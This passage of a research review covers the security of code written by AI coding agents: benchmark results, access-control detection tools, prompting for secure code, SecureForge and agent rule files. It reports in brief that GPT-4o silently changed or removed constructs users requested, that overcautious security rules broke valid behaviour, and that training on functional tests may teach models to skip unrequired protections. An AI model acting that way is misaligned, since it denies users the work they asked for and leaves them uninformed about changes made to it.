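Checkmarx, another company that sells application security, funded a study by Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report. Checkmarx says it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*). Kabanov gave 200 tasks from two existing benchmarks to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models produced working code on 83% to 95% of tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. But only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the security flaw the task was meant to test for.

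Kabanov also tested an instruction to follow best practice, which added 1 to 8 points on tasks set in real projects, much less than Wu's reminder added for three of the four models Wu tested. Asking the models to reason harder halved the number of working solutions and did not improve security. Having the model first list the likely attacks raised the secure-and-working rate to between 43% and 49%, and a security review afterwards raised it to between 47% and 56%. These extra steps used four or five times as much computation.

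The commercial interest that a company selling security tools has in publicising such results is unlikely to explain the finding. Wu's team, which includes the developers of one of the tested models, reported a rate at the lower end of Kabanov's range.

The studies differ on how much a better model helps. Kadam reran security tests on thirteen current models and found that security rises with general capability. In the replayed projects, moving from the weak model to the middle one helped a lot, but moving from the middle one to the strong one did not help. In one of Kabanov's tests, the model that wrote the most working code ranked last for security. Newer models probably write secure code more often, but security has improved much less than the ability to write working code.

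### Why the rates differ so much

GPT-5.6-Sol's measured success rate depends heavily on the test method. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, it wrote secure, working code for 31% of memory-safety tasks. Each solution had to pass a set of functional tests and, on average, about seven security tests. In Sun and colleagues' C and C++ tasks, which also concern memory safety, the model succeeded 91% of the time with secure code nearby and 42% without it. These solutions counted as successes if the project built and one known attack failed.

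| Study | Choice of tasks | Test of security | What counts as insecure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | Short programs designed around known weaknesses | Scanner and manual review | The intended weakness | About 40% of programs |
| BaxBench | Web backends written from scratch | Attacks | Any attack in the set succeeds | About half of working programs |
| Wu and colleagues | Hard cases among real vulnerabilities | Attacks | The known vulnerability | 72% to 82% of working programs |
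| Veracode | Short tasks on four types of weakness | Scanner | One of the four types | 38% of tasks on average |
| Kabanov, reported by Lagonsin | Snippets and real projects | The two benchmarks' own checks | The intended weakness | Two thirds to three quarters of working answers |
| *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* | Random sample of online applications | AI audit confirmed by people | Any vulnerability | 91% of applications |

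**Task selection** strongly affects the measured rate of secure code because the rate differs for each weakness. Veracode's average would rise by more than ten points if it dropped cross-site scripting and kept the other three types in equal numbers. An average across weaknesses therefore reflects the mix of tasks as much as the model. Wu and colleagues also selected difficult tasks, which probably lowered their rates.

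Scanners and attacks detect different flaws. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) used CodeQL to look for 12 weaknesses in AI-written Python. CodeQL could not detect six of them, so they had to use a language model to look for those instead. Tests that run the program can mislead too. Wu and colleagues found a SusVibes test that checks whether the program calls a particular protective function, so a program with a different but equally good protection might fail.

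**Counting any vulnerability** produces much higher failure rates than checking for a specific one. Of the online applications, 91% had at least one vulnerability, but a given vulnerability recurred in only 25.7% of the replayed runs. If an application involves ten independent security decisions and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, only 35% of such applications will have no vulnerabilities.

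The failure rate also depends on how failures are counted. Kimi-K3's code was both secure and working on 16.4% of Wu's tasks, working but insecure on 74.9%, and not working on most of the rest. The same results give a failure rate of 75% if working but insecure programs are counted as a share of all tasks, 82% if they are counted as a share of working programs, and 84% if every task without a secure and working solution counts as a failure.

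### Ordinary tasks and human programmers

The benchmarks contain only tasks where a vulnerability is known to be possible, so these figures don't measure how often everyday requests lead to one. Many real requests, such as changing the colour of a button, offer little opportunity for a vulnerability. If, hypothetically, ten requests in a hundred involve a security decision and the agent gets a quarter of those right, seven or eight of the hundred will introduce a vulnerability. Nobody seems to have measured the real number, but a team with access to an agent's logs could do so by drawing requests at random and having specialists attack the resulting programs.

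The sample of online applications avoids this problem, since nobody chose them for their weaknesses. But each item in the sample is an entire application, typically with thousands of lines of code, and all the applications were open source. Companies with reviewers and private code may get better results from the same agents.

The evidence for a comparison with human programmers is even weaker. Each of Wu's tasks exists only because somebody had already written a vulnerable version, so the original programmers failed every task by construction. A study by Asare and colleagues has the same limitation, because it had Copilot write code again at places where people had introduced vulnerabilities in C and C++. Kadam reports that Copilot in that study reproduced the vulnerable version more often than the repaired one, but less consistently than a human developer would. Morkonda and colleagues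 read the same study as showing that models and people perform about equally well.

Experiments such as Perry's and Sandoval's compare people who have an assistant with people who don't, so they don't measure how often agents write secure code without being asked. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* reports broken access control in 64% of its sample of online applications, alongside OWASP's figure of 3.74% for software in general. The paper warns against comparing the two figures directly because their scope and detection methods differ so much.

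A fair comparison would give professional programmers Wu's specifications without mentioning security, then run the same hidden tests on their code. They would probably miss some of the same vulnerabilities, since the original vulnerabilities got into released software.

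## Weaknesses visible in the code and weaknesses of design

Agents in Wu and colleagues' benchmark did worst where the right protection depended on an unstated policy. Better programming skill will not prevent all of these failures, because some of the information the agent needs is in neither the code nor any published standard. The more of this information is missing, the less a default requirement can demand.

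### A test for telling them apart

A weakness is pattern-level if a competent programmer could recognize and repair it by looking at one piece of code, without knowing the purpose of the surrounding system. It is design-level if the programmer would first have to learn something about the system, such as who may see which data.

Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, illustrate the difference with two functions from one invoicing application. Both require the visitor to log in. In simplified form, their central lines are:

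```python
db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE memo LIKE '%{q}%'")   # search
Invoice.query.filter(Invoice.id == invoice_id).first()          # open one invoice
```

The first line builds a database command from the visitor's search text, which is wrong in every application. The second line fetches any invoice the visitor requests by number. Each invoice in this application belongs to one account, so the line lets customers read each other's invoices. The same line would be correct in an application where all users share the invoices, and nothing in the line shows which kind of application it belongs to.

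Many weaknesses fall between these two. MITRE gives each weakness in its catalogue a level of abstraction, and its *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A06:2025* explains the levels by how many of five dimensions (behaviour, property, technology, language and resource) a description covers. Variants, the most specific weaknesses, cover three to five dimensions, base weaknesses cover two or three, and classes cover one or two. A pillar is a theme that many weaknesses share. A programmer who finds a file of readable card numbers will immediately recognise "Cleartext Storage in a File or on Disk", which is a variant. To rule out "Missing Encryption of Sensitive Data", which is a class, somebody has to list the data that the business considers sensitive.

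The levels measure how general a description is, so they match the test only roughly. "Plaintext Storage of a Password" and "Incorrect Privilege Assignment" are both base weaknesses, but only someone who knows which privileges a person should have can recognise the second.

OWASP's category "insecure design" doesn't separate design weaknesses from those visible in the code either. Cornucopia's *Insecure Design* reproduces OWASP's explanation that a perfect implementation cannot fix an insecure design, because nobody created the control it needed. But the category includes all four weaknesses just named, along with "Use of Potentially Dangerous Function", which a reader can spot in the code without knowing the design. MITRE took the category's list of weaknesses from OWASP's mappings and plans to improve it with OWASP.

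### The importer's weaknesses under the test

Path traversal in the project importer is close to a pattern-level weakness, one visible in the code itself. The code joins each file name to `project.folder`, so a reader can see where the files should go and add a check that they stay there. The check assumes a little about the application's purpose, but hardly any application needs to let a stranger's archive write elsewhere on the disk.

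Unsafe deserialisation is also pattern-level. A reader who sees `pickle.load` applied to an uploaded file can recognise the weakness without knowing anything about teams or projects. The repair also involves the export function and old archives, but the reader can work that out from the code.

Unlimited decompression falls between the two kinds of weakness. The code shows that the importer sets no limit on what it unpacks, and almost any limit is better than none. But the right limit depends on the users, since an architect's project may be a thousand times larger than a choir's rehearsal folder.

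The link has both a weakness visible in the code and a weakness of design. A reader of the code can see that the server will fetch any address a visitor types, and can propose refusing internal ones. But the company may keep its archives on an internal file server and want the importer to reach them. According to Nordic APIs' *OWASP Top Ten 2025*, OWASP merged server-side request forgery into broken access control in 2025. This makes sense, because the importer lets anyone who supplies a link use the server's network access, and somebody has to decide who may use it and for which destinations.

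Missing authorisation is the clearest design-level weakness of the five. Someone reading the code may suspect that the importer needs a permission check, but can't write the body of `allows_import` without knowing who the owner wants to allow.

### Why a missing check is hard to find

A missing check leaves no pattern for a scanner to match. Not finding a check in one function proves little, because it may be somewhere else. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the forms a check can take. The program may compare the record's owner with the user, fetch only records that belong to the user, call a permission function deep in another module, or apply a filter in a file that the function doesn't refer to. Duarte and colleagues therefore call a missing check "a claim about the whole application". The applications they studied had a median of 220 routes (combinations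 of an address and an action that the program accepts), and the largest had 999.

Finding a check doesn't settle the matter, since it may not restrict anyone. Yang and colleagues found an example in a business-intelligence platform whose users have access tokens, secret keys that let their own programs log in. Translated into Python and simplified, the function that deletes a token looks like this:

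```python
record = {"owner": current_user.id, "token": token_id}
if not may_delete(current_user, record):
    abort(403)
db.run("DELETE FROM tokens WHERE id = %s", [token_id])
```

The function fills in the current user as the token's owner instead of looking up the real owner, so `may_delete` approves everybody. Any user who learns the identifier of someone else's token can delete that token. Yang and colleagues asked a language model to find authorisation flaws in this code, and it reported none. When they asked whether the code restricted deletion, the model cited the useless check. A careful reader can tell without knowing the policy that a check which always passes is a mistake, so this flaw is closer to the pattern-level end than a missing check would be.

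Defenses that run outside the program have a similar difficulty. *BACGUARD* (2026) points out that a web application firewall, which filters requests before they reach the application, cannot tell whether a request is abusive when the answer depends on ownership records in the application's database.

Duarte and colleagues tried to find missing and faulty checks by having agents work out the policy first. Their system, ABSENTIA, lists every route in an application and gives each to a separate agent. The agent states what the route should guarantee, for example that only the account that owns an invoice can open it. The agent then looks for the code that enforces it and tries to describe a request that the program would accept but the guarantee forbids. If it succeeds, it reports the route.

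The test set contained 30 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 25 open-source projects. Two widely used scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, found none of them. The agents, which all ran on the same model, MiniMax-2.5, did better:

| Method | Vulnerabilities found | Average number of reports | Reports that a second model confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent searches the project freely | 3 of 30 | 6 | 74% |
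| A separate agent for each route | 18 of 30 | 119 | 41% |
| The same, but each agent must describe a forbidden request | 19 of 30 | 77 | 51% |

Most of the improvement came from making the agents look everywhere. The free agent could take 200 steps but used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it considered itself finished. Requiring a forbidden request removed a third of the reports without reducing the number of known vulnerabilities found. It is doubtful that the requirement made the reports more accurate, because a human reviewer confirmed 42% of sampled reports with it and 43% without it. Duarte and colleagues did not try a stronger model as the free agent, so current leading models may do better than three in 30.

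Yang and colleagues' system, FLINT, relies less on the model's judgement. The model lists the places where a program reads or changes stored data and cites the checks that protect them. A conventional program then traces the values in each check to their origin. It accepts a check only if the code supports the claim that the check restricts this user's access to this object. It rejects the token check because none of the values in that check comes from the stored token. On 69 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, FLINT flagged 85.2% of the vulnerable versions, while the same model alone flagged 46.7%. FLINT also found 112 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source applications, including Gitea and Grafana.

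### What a standard can and cannot supply

Duarte and colleagues write an access policy as a relation, permitted(*u*, *r*), which is true when user *u* may act on resource *r*. The requirement to enforce access control then becomes:

for every user *u* and resource *r*, if the program lets *u* act on *r*, then permitted(*u*, *r*) is true

A standard can require every application to control access, but the developers of each application have to decide who may access what. *V8*, the authorisation chapter of OWASP's ASVS, requires developers to document their authorisation rules and to give users access only to what their defined permissions allow. Other OWASP guidance also leaves this choice to developers. For example, Cornucopia's *C7* presents several access control designs for them to consider, such as granting access according to a person's identity and need to know.

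Until somebody defines the relation, a tester has nothing to compare the program with. For the importer, at least three policies are plausible:

| Who tries to import into a team | If members may import | If only the owner may import | If guests may import too |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's owner | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Another member | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
| A guest of the team | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
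| A user from another team | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

An importer that admits all members but no guests is correct under the first policy, too permissive under the second and too strict under the third. The agent cannot learn from ASVS or the CWE catalogue which policy applies. A default requirement can therefore oblige the agent to have a policy and enforce it, but the policy's content has to come from the owner or the system itself.

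Rahman and colleagues found the same problem when they had a model judge finished programs. Nearly all their tasks on resource limits tested for a specific limit that the request never stated. The model could not check programs against a number it did not have, and in its yes-or-no verdicts on these tasks it tended to rate insecure programs as safer than secure ones.

This limit still leaves room for defaults. All three policies in the table let the owner in and keep outsiders out. The importer's address contains a team number, which suggests that the teams are separate, and an owner who wanted strangers to add projects would probably say so. The agent can therefore enforce those two rows without asking. The original importer lets in any logged-in user, which breaks a rule found in every plausible policy, so the lack of a stated policy doesn't justify it. Only the rows for members and guests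 need an answer from the owner.

### Inferring the policy, denying by default and asking

An agent can sometimes find the access policy in the code. OWASP's *Access Control*, a page from its archived wiki, notes that the policy may be implicit. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) observes that web applications seldom come with a written policy, which is why researchers have long tried to recover implicit ones. MACE, an earlier tool the paper describes, checks whether a program protects its database operations consistently.

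FLINT makes a similar comparison, flagging a function if at least two others that handle the same type of object have a stronger check. In the business-intelligence platform, the deletion function stands out because the functions that list and replace tokens fetch only the current user's tokens. An agent makes the same kind of comparison when it copies a rule for the importer from the function that handles ordinary uploads.

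Inferring a missing check from other functions works best in a mature application where most functions already include the checks they need. A new project has no other functions to compare, and if every existing function lacks the check, comparing them won't reveal the omission. Sun and colleagues' experiments suggest that an agent may then copy it. Even in established projects, roughly half of ABSENTIA's reports were not confirmed on review. A false report takes some of a reviewer's time, but an agent that silently acted on every such inference would build the wrong ones into the program. An agent can therefore use inference to propose checks for the owner to confirm, but relying on it to decide between member and guest access is riskier.

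A program that denies by default refuses every action that no rule allows. New functions start locked, and developers must write the rules that open them, as the security company Palo Alto Networks explains. For the importer, the shortest rule that passes the functional tests allows access to anyone who has logged in, which moves the original vulnerability into the rule.

Denying requests by default leaves much open, as a specification in *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (2026) shows. It describes a program that controls who may do what. The program must answer "DENY" to any valid request that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any that permit it. But its decisions depend on a fixed table of rules, which somebody has to write before the program can allow anything.

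Research on the permissions of coding agents suggests that agents should ask. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026) examined 143 actions that exceeded an agent's authority and found that 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of the agent's tools. When the researchers stated the rules and ran the tasks again, the agents proposed no such actions.

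The agent can make its question easy to answer by filling in one column of the import table with its best guesses and showing the table to the owner. Correcting four rows takes less thought than writing a policy from scratch. If the agent saves the corrected table with the code, the project has a start on the documentation that ASVS requires, a tester can turn each row into a test, and an agent in a later session can read the table.

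### What a framework can decide in advance

A web framework supplies the common parts of a web application, and its designers can make some security decisions for everyone who uses it. Vaughan considers the choice of framework the most effective way to improve security, citing agents' "security compliance" of 92–96% with FastAPI, a Python framework, and 73–75% with Next.js, a JavaScript one.

The figures come from *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), the original report on the twelve-session test mentioned earlier. Each agent received six prompts in a row and built a web application with logins, uploads, search and an administrator's area. Ong and Vikati then ran 33 attacks and other checks. The percentages refer only to the 25 that covered requirements stated in the prompts. Those prompts had supplied the access policy, with requirements such as "Users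 should only see their own jobs".

Excluding six tests that FastAPI's ready-made components make easier to pass, such as checks on the format of incoming data, reduces the gap between the frameworks from 23 points to about 12. All six Next.js applications also failed the study's functional check, so some of the remaining gap may come from features that did not work properly.

FastAPI had no advantage on the other eight tests, which covered protections that the prompts did not mention. Every FastAPI application passed three of the eight, while the Next.js applications passed three or four. All twelve applications blocked path traversal, but none added the security headers that the tests checked for. The sample is small and the models date from early 2026. Ong and Vikati point out that many companies limit login attempts outside the application, so the lack of such a limit in all twelve is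 not necessarily a flaw. Still, the study does not support the idea that a good framework makes agents meet unstated requirements in general.

Frameworks are more useful where the safe choice is the same for nearly everyone. Both agents prevented SQL injection on both frameworks, for instance, because the usual database tools already keep user input separate from commands. A framework can do something similar for part of authorisation by making it easy to search only among the current user's own records:

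```python
team = current_user.teams.get(team_id)
```

If the importer finds its team this way, a user from another team gets an error, so the developer doesn't need a separate check. This resolves the last row of the import table. This lookup can't distinguish a member from a guest if both have the team in their list, so the owner still has to decide whether guests may import.

### Threat modelling by agents

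Developers can use threat modelling to find such open decisions before anyone writes code. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) describes the usual steps: draw the system and the data that moves through it, look for threats using a fixed list of categories, and rank the threats. STRIDE, a common list, has six categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

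An agent checking the importer for information disclosure would ask what a link could fetch from the internal network. To check for elevation of privilege, it would ask whether a guest could do something reserved for members. An agent that goes through the categories has a good chance of noticing both risks, even though the request mentions neither.

Several systems now draft threat models. According to Vaughan, OpenAI's Codex Security builds one for each code base and tests suspected vulnerabilities in an isolated environment. *ASTRIDE* (2025) presents a threat-modelling platform for applications that contain AI agents. But there is little evidence on whether these threat models contain the right questions. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tests whether language models can sort six known threats into the correct STRIDE categories, which is much easier than noticing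 that nobody has decided what guests may do. More encouragingly, Kabanov found that models wrote more secure code after listing the likely attacks, although the study's tests already contained the answers that an owner would have to give.

Ranking the threats also requires knowledge of the business. OWASP's text on insecure design lists a lack of business risk profiling (working out what the business stands to lose) as one cause. An agent can warn that a guest might fill a team's workspace with unwanted projects, but the owner knows whether the guests are clients who only look at drawings or freelancers who produce half of them.

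## Asking for secure code in the prompt

A user with no time for threat modelling can ask for secure code. This often helps, which is puzzling because the request usually contains nothing about security that the model had not learnt in training.

### Four kinds of request

| Kind of request | Example for the importer | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | "Make sure the code is secure." | The news that security matters in this task |
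| Named weakness or standard | "Avoid path traversal" or "Follow OWASP" | A pointer to part of what the model has learnt |
| Assigned role | "You are a security expert." | A kind of author to imitate |
| Critique and revision | "Find the security problems in this code", then "Fix them" | A second look, with the finished code in view |

Only critique and revision gives the model something new to work on, its own code, but it takes at least two more model calls, whereas the other three methods add a few words to the prompt. Naming a weakness can also add information if it describes the situation. For example, "Avoid path traversal, because strangers will upload these archives" adds the fact that the files come from strangers. Otherwise, the added words only direct the model to knowledge it already has.

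### An early comparison on GPT models

Bruni, Gabrielli and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models*, tested all four kinds on 202 Python tasks, each likely to produce a particular weakness. They ran each wording ten times and counted a program as vulnerable only if two scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, both found the expected weakness. The table shows how the share of vulnerable programs under each wording compared with the share under the plain request.

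| Request | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder to follow best practices for secure code | +16% | −32% | −39% |
| Instruction to avoid all CWE weaknesses | +11% | −40% | −51% |
| Role of a "very security-aware" developer | +8% | −47% | −56% |
| One round of critique and revision | −25% | −50% | −65% |

The weakest model's code became less secure when the prompt asked for security, while the strongest model's improved the most. The ranking of the four kinds of request is less certain. A similar role, "software security expert", achieved only 35% on GPT-4o-mini, while the plain reminder "Generate secure Python code for the following" achieved 46%. Describing the weakness the task was likely to produce achieved 28%. The exact wording therefore mattered at least as much as the kind of request. Bruni and colleagues did not test whether the differences were statistically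 significant.

Their measure also misses many weaknesses. When they told GPT-4o to include the expected weakness on purpose, both scanners found it in only 19% of programs, compared with 7% for the plain request. The result for the role prompt is different when every warning from either scanner is counted. The prompt lowered GPT-4o's average from 1.27 to 1.09 warnings per program, a drop of 14%, while a round of critique and revision lowered it to 0.40.

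These models are now several generations old, but later results on reminders are similar. *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026) reports that security-aware prompts reduced the vulnerability rate by 37% to 45%, depending on the model. The one-sentence reminder that Wu and colleagues tested on coding agents also helped three of the four models.

### Naming a standard or summarising it

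*Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (Urmi, Pourleyli et al., 2026) found that adding the names of security standards to a request for secure code made almost no difference. On 424 Python tasks, scanners flagged 72.6% of GPT-4o's programs when the prompt asked for secure code and named OWASP, CERT and MITRE's Top 25, 72.5% when the same prompt left out the names, and 76.3% when the prompt didn't mention security. This suggests that the names didn't help the model recall the standards' rules.

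Asking for security had little effect partly because many of the tasks call for a dangerous construct, such as Python's `eval`, which runs text as code. On those tasks, the model could avoid a warning only by disobeying the instructions. This was true whether or not the prompt included the names, so it doesn't explain why the names made no difference.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealSec-bench*, gave models a summary of the guidance instead of its name. They condensed OWASP's secure coding practices into five directives:

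- Validate all inputs against lists of permitted values, and encode outputs for the place where they will appear.
- Authenticate users securely, and enforce access control on the server with as few privileges as possible.
- Use well-tested cryptographic libraries and algorithms.
- Handle errors without exposing details of the system, and keep sensitive data out of logs.
- Configure the software securely, and avoid components with known vulnerabilities.

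They then asked five models to rewrite 105 functions from open-source Java projects, each of which had contained a vulnerability. The projects' own tests checked whether the code worked. CodeQL scanned the rewrites for vulnerabilities, and a panel of language models filtered out its false alarms.

| Model | Working, without directives | Working, with directives | Secure and working, without | Secure and working, with |
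|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9 | 13 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 17 | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14 | 13 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12 | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| All five (of 525) | 68 | 65 | 27 | 30 |

With security directives in the prompt, the average share of functions that were both secure and working rose from 5.14% to 5.71%, or three more functions in 525 attempts. This is weak evidence that the directives are useless, because only 13% of the functions worked without them, which left little room for improvement. The models also had to write each function from a description, without being able to compile it or explore the project as a coding agent would.

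The directives also fitted the tasks poorly. More than half of the tasks concerned log injection, but the directive that mentions logs is about keeping secrets out of them. The relevant advice is in the general directive on inputs and outputs, and the model has to treat a log as an output to apply it.

### SecureForge

A developer can base the instructions on the mistakes a particular model makes instead of condensing a standard. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates this. In three steps, its program produces a system prompt, which is text the model receives before every user's request.

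SecureForge finds harmless prompts that lead models to write insecure code. For each weakness in the CWE Top 25, a language model turns MITRE's examples into ordinary programming tasks that don't mention attacks or vulnerabilities. The model under test then writes code for each task, and SecureForge keeps the tasks for which Semgrep reports a weakness.

**Multiplying them.** A language model rewrites each task into a different one that needs the same techniques. SecureForge runs the new task several times to estimate how often it leads to insecure code, then decides whether to move on to it:

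probability of moving = min(1, failure rate of the new task ÷ failure rate of the current task)

SecureForge always accepts a rewritten task that fails at least as often as the current one. If the current task fails 60% of the time and the new one 30%, it accepts the new one half the time and otherwise tries another rewrite. Over many rounds, this builds a varied collection in which tasks that often fail are common. Each rewrite starts from the latest task, not the original, so the collection drifts further from MITRE's examples than it would with simple paraphrasing.

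**Improving the system prompt.** SecureForge starts with a generic system prompt and has the model attempt tasks from the collection. GPT-5.4 then proposes a better prompt based on the code, the weaknesses Semgrep found and their line numbers. SecureForge keeps the prompts that lead to the fewest warnings and repeats the process.

On new tasks, SecureForge's finished prompts reduced the rate of insecure code by up to 48%, and the share of programs that passed their functional tests hardly changed. The prompts also helped on 203 tasks adapted from real sessions with coding agents, which SecureForge had not used in its search. By contrast, when Einstein and colleagues asked for secure code and named the relevant weaknesses, 23% of the programs still had one.

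The improvement over ordinary reminders is less impressive than it sounds, because the prompt labelled "Secure" tells the model only to write "production code" and turn off debugging features. Most users would write a stronger reminder. Semgrep also guided the search and scored the result, so some of the gain may come from avoiding the patterns it detects. All the tests used single answers in Python, not an agent working through a project.

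Two weaknesses, code injection and missing authentication, did not improve much. Einstein and colleagues suspect that authentication depends on design decisions that can't be made within a single file.

### Why a reminder works on a model that already has the knowledge

A language model writes code by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. When it reaches the importer's settings file, both `pickle.load` and `json.load` are plausible, but the existing export function makes `pickle.load` more likely. A reminder to write secure code can lead the model to choose `json.load` instead, even though the reminder adds no facts.

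There is good evidence that models have the relevant security knowledge while they write insecure code. Morkonda and colleagues describe a model that left a flaw in its code and added the comment "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues averaged a model's internal activity over secure code and over matching insecure code, and used the difference between the two averages as a measure of security. By this measure, models' internal activity often reflected a flaw as they wrote it. Adding the difference to a model's activity as it wrote made the code more secure.

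*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) found a similar gap between representing a flaw and avoiding it. A simple classifier using a small Llama model's internal activity could tell safe from vulnerable code with 71% to 87% accuracy. But the components that best distinguished the two were mostly not the ones that affected what the model wrote. Adjusting the influential components reduced unsafe deserialisation from 64.7% of answers to none, and 94.1% of the answers were still correct. The classifier may have picked up superficial clues such as the word `pickle`, but the adjustment shows that the model could already write the safe version.

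It is less clear why models don't use this knowledge without a reminder. One possibility is that many considerations compete for the model's attention as it writes, and mentioning security gives it more weight. The model may also take the request literally, treating it as complete and leaving out whatever it doesn't mention. Wu and colleagues suggest that training on tests is another possible cause. Developers reward models for code that passes functional tests, and a path check doesn't increase the reward if no test includes a malicious archive.

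Some results suggest that models take requests literally. Kimi-K3 left out protections that Wu's specifications did not mention, and in the replayed online applications, highly detailed requests led to the most vulnerabilities. In the same replays, adding "ready for production" worked as well as adding security instructions. The phrase may have changed how the model interpreted the task, but the model may also associate "production" with security.

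SecureForge offers weak evidence for attention as the explanation. Tasks written directly from MITRE's descriptions of weaknesses led to insecure code less often than the harmless-sounding ones, although neither set was meant to make the model more careful. However, the two sets also differed in other ways. Extra effort seems a poor explanation, since Wu's agents took about as many steps on their secure solutions as on their working but insecure ones.

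Three experiments could separate the explanations:

| Experiment | Attention | Literal reading | Habit from tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention an old security incident without asking for anything | Security improves | Little change | Little change |
| Say that the request is incomplete, without mentioning security | Little change | Security improves | Little change |
| Test one model before and after training on functional tests | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | The reminder matters more after training |

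Each experiment also needs a version of the prompt that replaces the security reminder with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. *The Language of Security* (2026) found that removing a single phrase from a prompt can change how likely the code is to be insecure, so some of a reminder's apparent effect could come just from changing the wording.

More than one explanation may be right. For instance, training on tests could teach a model to read requests literally. The remedy depends on the cause. If the problem is attention, almost any cue will help. If the problem is literal reading, the agent needs to be told once that security is part of every request. If the problem is habit, developers have to change what they reward in training.

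### What asking costs

Critique and revision was the most effective request in Bruni's comparison, but it also broke the most working code. On a standard set of small programming problems, GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 86.8% to 76.7% after one round. The scanners had found no vulnerabilities in any of the answers, so there was little or nothing to fix. The role prompt left the rate almost unchanged at 86.7%.

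Specific guidance can also make the code too strict. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* gave models the CWE records relevant to each task, which improved security but reduced the share of working code. In one task, four of five programs rejected ordinary lists of preferred languages, such as `en-US, en; q=0.9`. This is overcompliance, which means applying a security rule where it doesn't fit and breaking behaviour that should work. An agent that applies the directive on permitted values too strictly might write an importer that refuses a choir's folder because its name contains "Fauré".

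Sometimes the model replaces what the user asked for. Urmi and colleagues checked 15 tasks by hand and found that GPT-4o had changed or removed a requested but unsafe construct in three of them with the plain prompt, and in nine or ten with the security prompts. Replacing `eval` with a safer function is often an improvement, but not for a teacher preparing an exercise on `eval`. The model did not mention these changes, though a sentence of explanation would have let the user object.

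Current agents seem to lose less functionality when the prompt asks for secure code. Wu's security reminder hardly changed the share of working code. Those agents could build the project and run their own tests, so they had a chance to notice when a new security check broke something.

However much models improve, someone still has to think of asking for secure code. Morkonda and colleagues note that the best results may require users to name exact measures, such as hashing passwords with a salt. The choir director can't do that, and even engineers who know the common vulnerabilities often don't mention them in their prompts. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) argues that people who struggle to explain to a model what they want have almost no chance of spotting a vulnerability in the result. The paper didn't test this on users, but the people who most need a security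 reminder in the prompt are plausibly the least likely to write one.

### Whether the gain supports a default

If adding "make sure the code is secure" to a prompt makes code more secure, the company that supplies the agent can add it once for everyone, rather than leaving it to users who want security, because the sentence is the same for the choir director and the engineer.

Agents write more secure code when reminded to, which suggests that they don't already do so by default and supports making it a requirement. This argument doesn't apply to weaknesses that persist after the reminder, such as request forgery.

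An agent could include a short security reminder in every task by default, since reminders did little harm to working code in most of these tests. A full round of critique and revision is better kept for security-sensitive code, such as an importer that accepts files from strangers.

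## Rule files and security guides for agents

A rule file is a text file of standing instructions, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, that a coding agent loads at the start of a session, so a security reminder in it applies to every task in the project. The file can hold far more than a one-sentence reminder, and several organisations have written security guides for it. In tests, some of this guidance made code more secure and some had almost no effect. One file made an agent fail functional tests that it had passed without the file.

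### How a rule file reaches the model

A language model retains nothing between sessions, so the program that runs it adds the rule file to the model's input before the user's first request. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code loads `CLAUDE.md` from the current folder and every folder above it, along with the user's personal file and any file that a company's administrators have installed on the machine. It joins these files, so a project's rules don't replace the company's.

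Rules loaded this way take up space in the context window during every task, even one that only changes the colour of a button. Claude Code has two ways to load guidance only when it is relevant. A path-scoped rule lists files and loads when the agent reads one of them. A skill is a separate document that loads when the user asks for it or the model selects it for the task.

Folder-scoped rules and skills can both fail to load when they are needed. A rule scoped to the `uploads` folder won't load if the agent writes the importer elsewhere and never reads a file in `uploads`. A skill on unpacking archives helps only if the model realises that archives are a security matter, and a model that realises this may not need the skill.

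Anthropic describes rule files as "context, not enforced configuration". The model usually follows them but can ignore them. To block an action regardless of what the model decides, a developer needs a permission rule or a hook, a script that runs before the agent's action and can block it. Anthropic also recommends keeping each file under 200 lines because models follow longer files less reliably. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that nobody had tested similar advice on length in a controlled comparison.

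Few security rules in `CLAUDE.md` files can be enforced as permission rules. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, used a language model to compare 870 security rules from 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files with Claude Code's built-in controls, and two security practitioners checked a sample. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how close the match had to be. The controls can block the command `npm publish`, for example, but they can't enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens" because they match commands and file paths and don't check what a commit contains.

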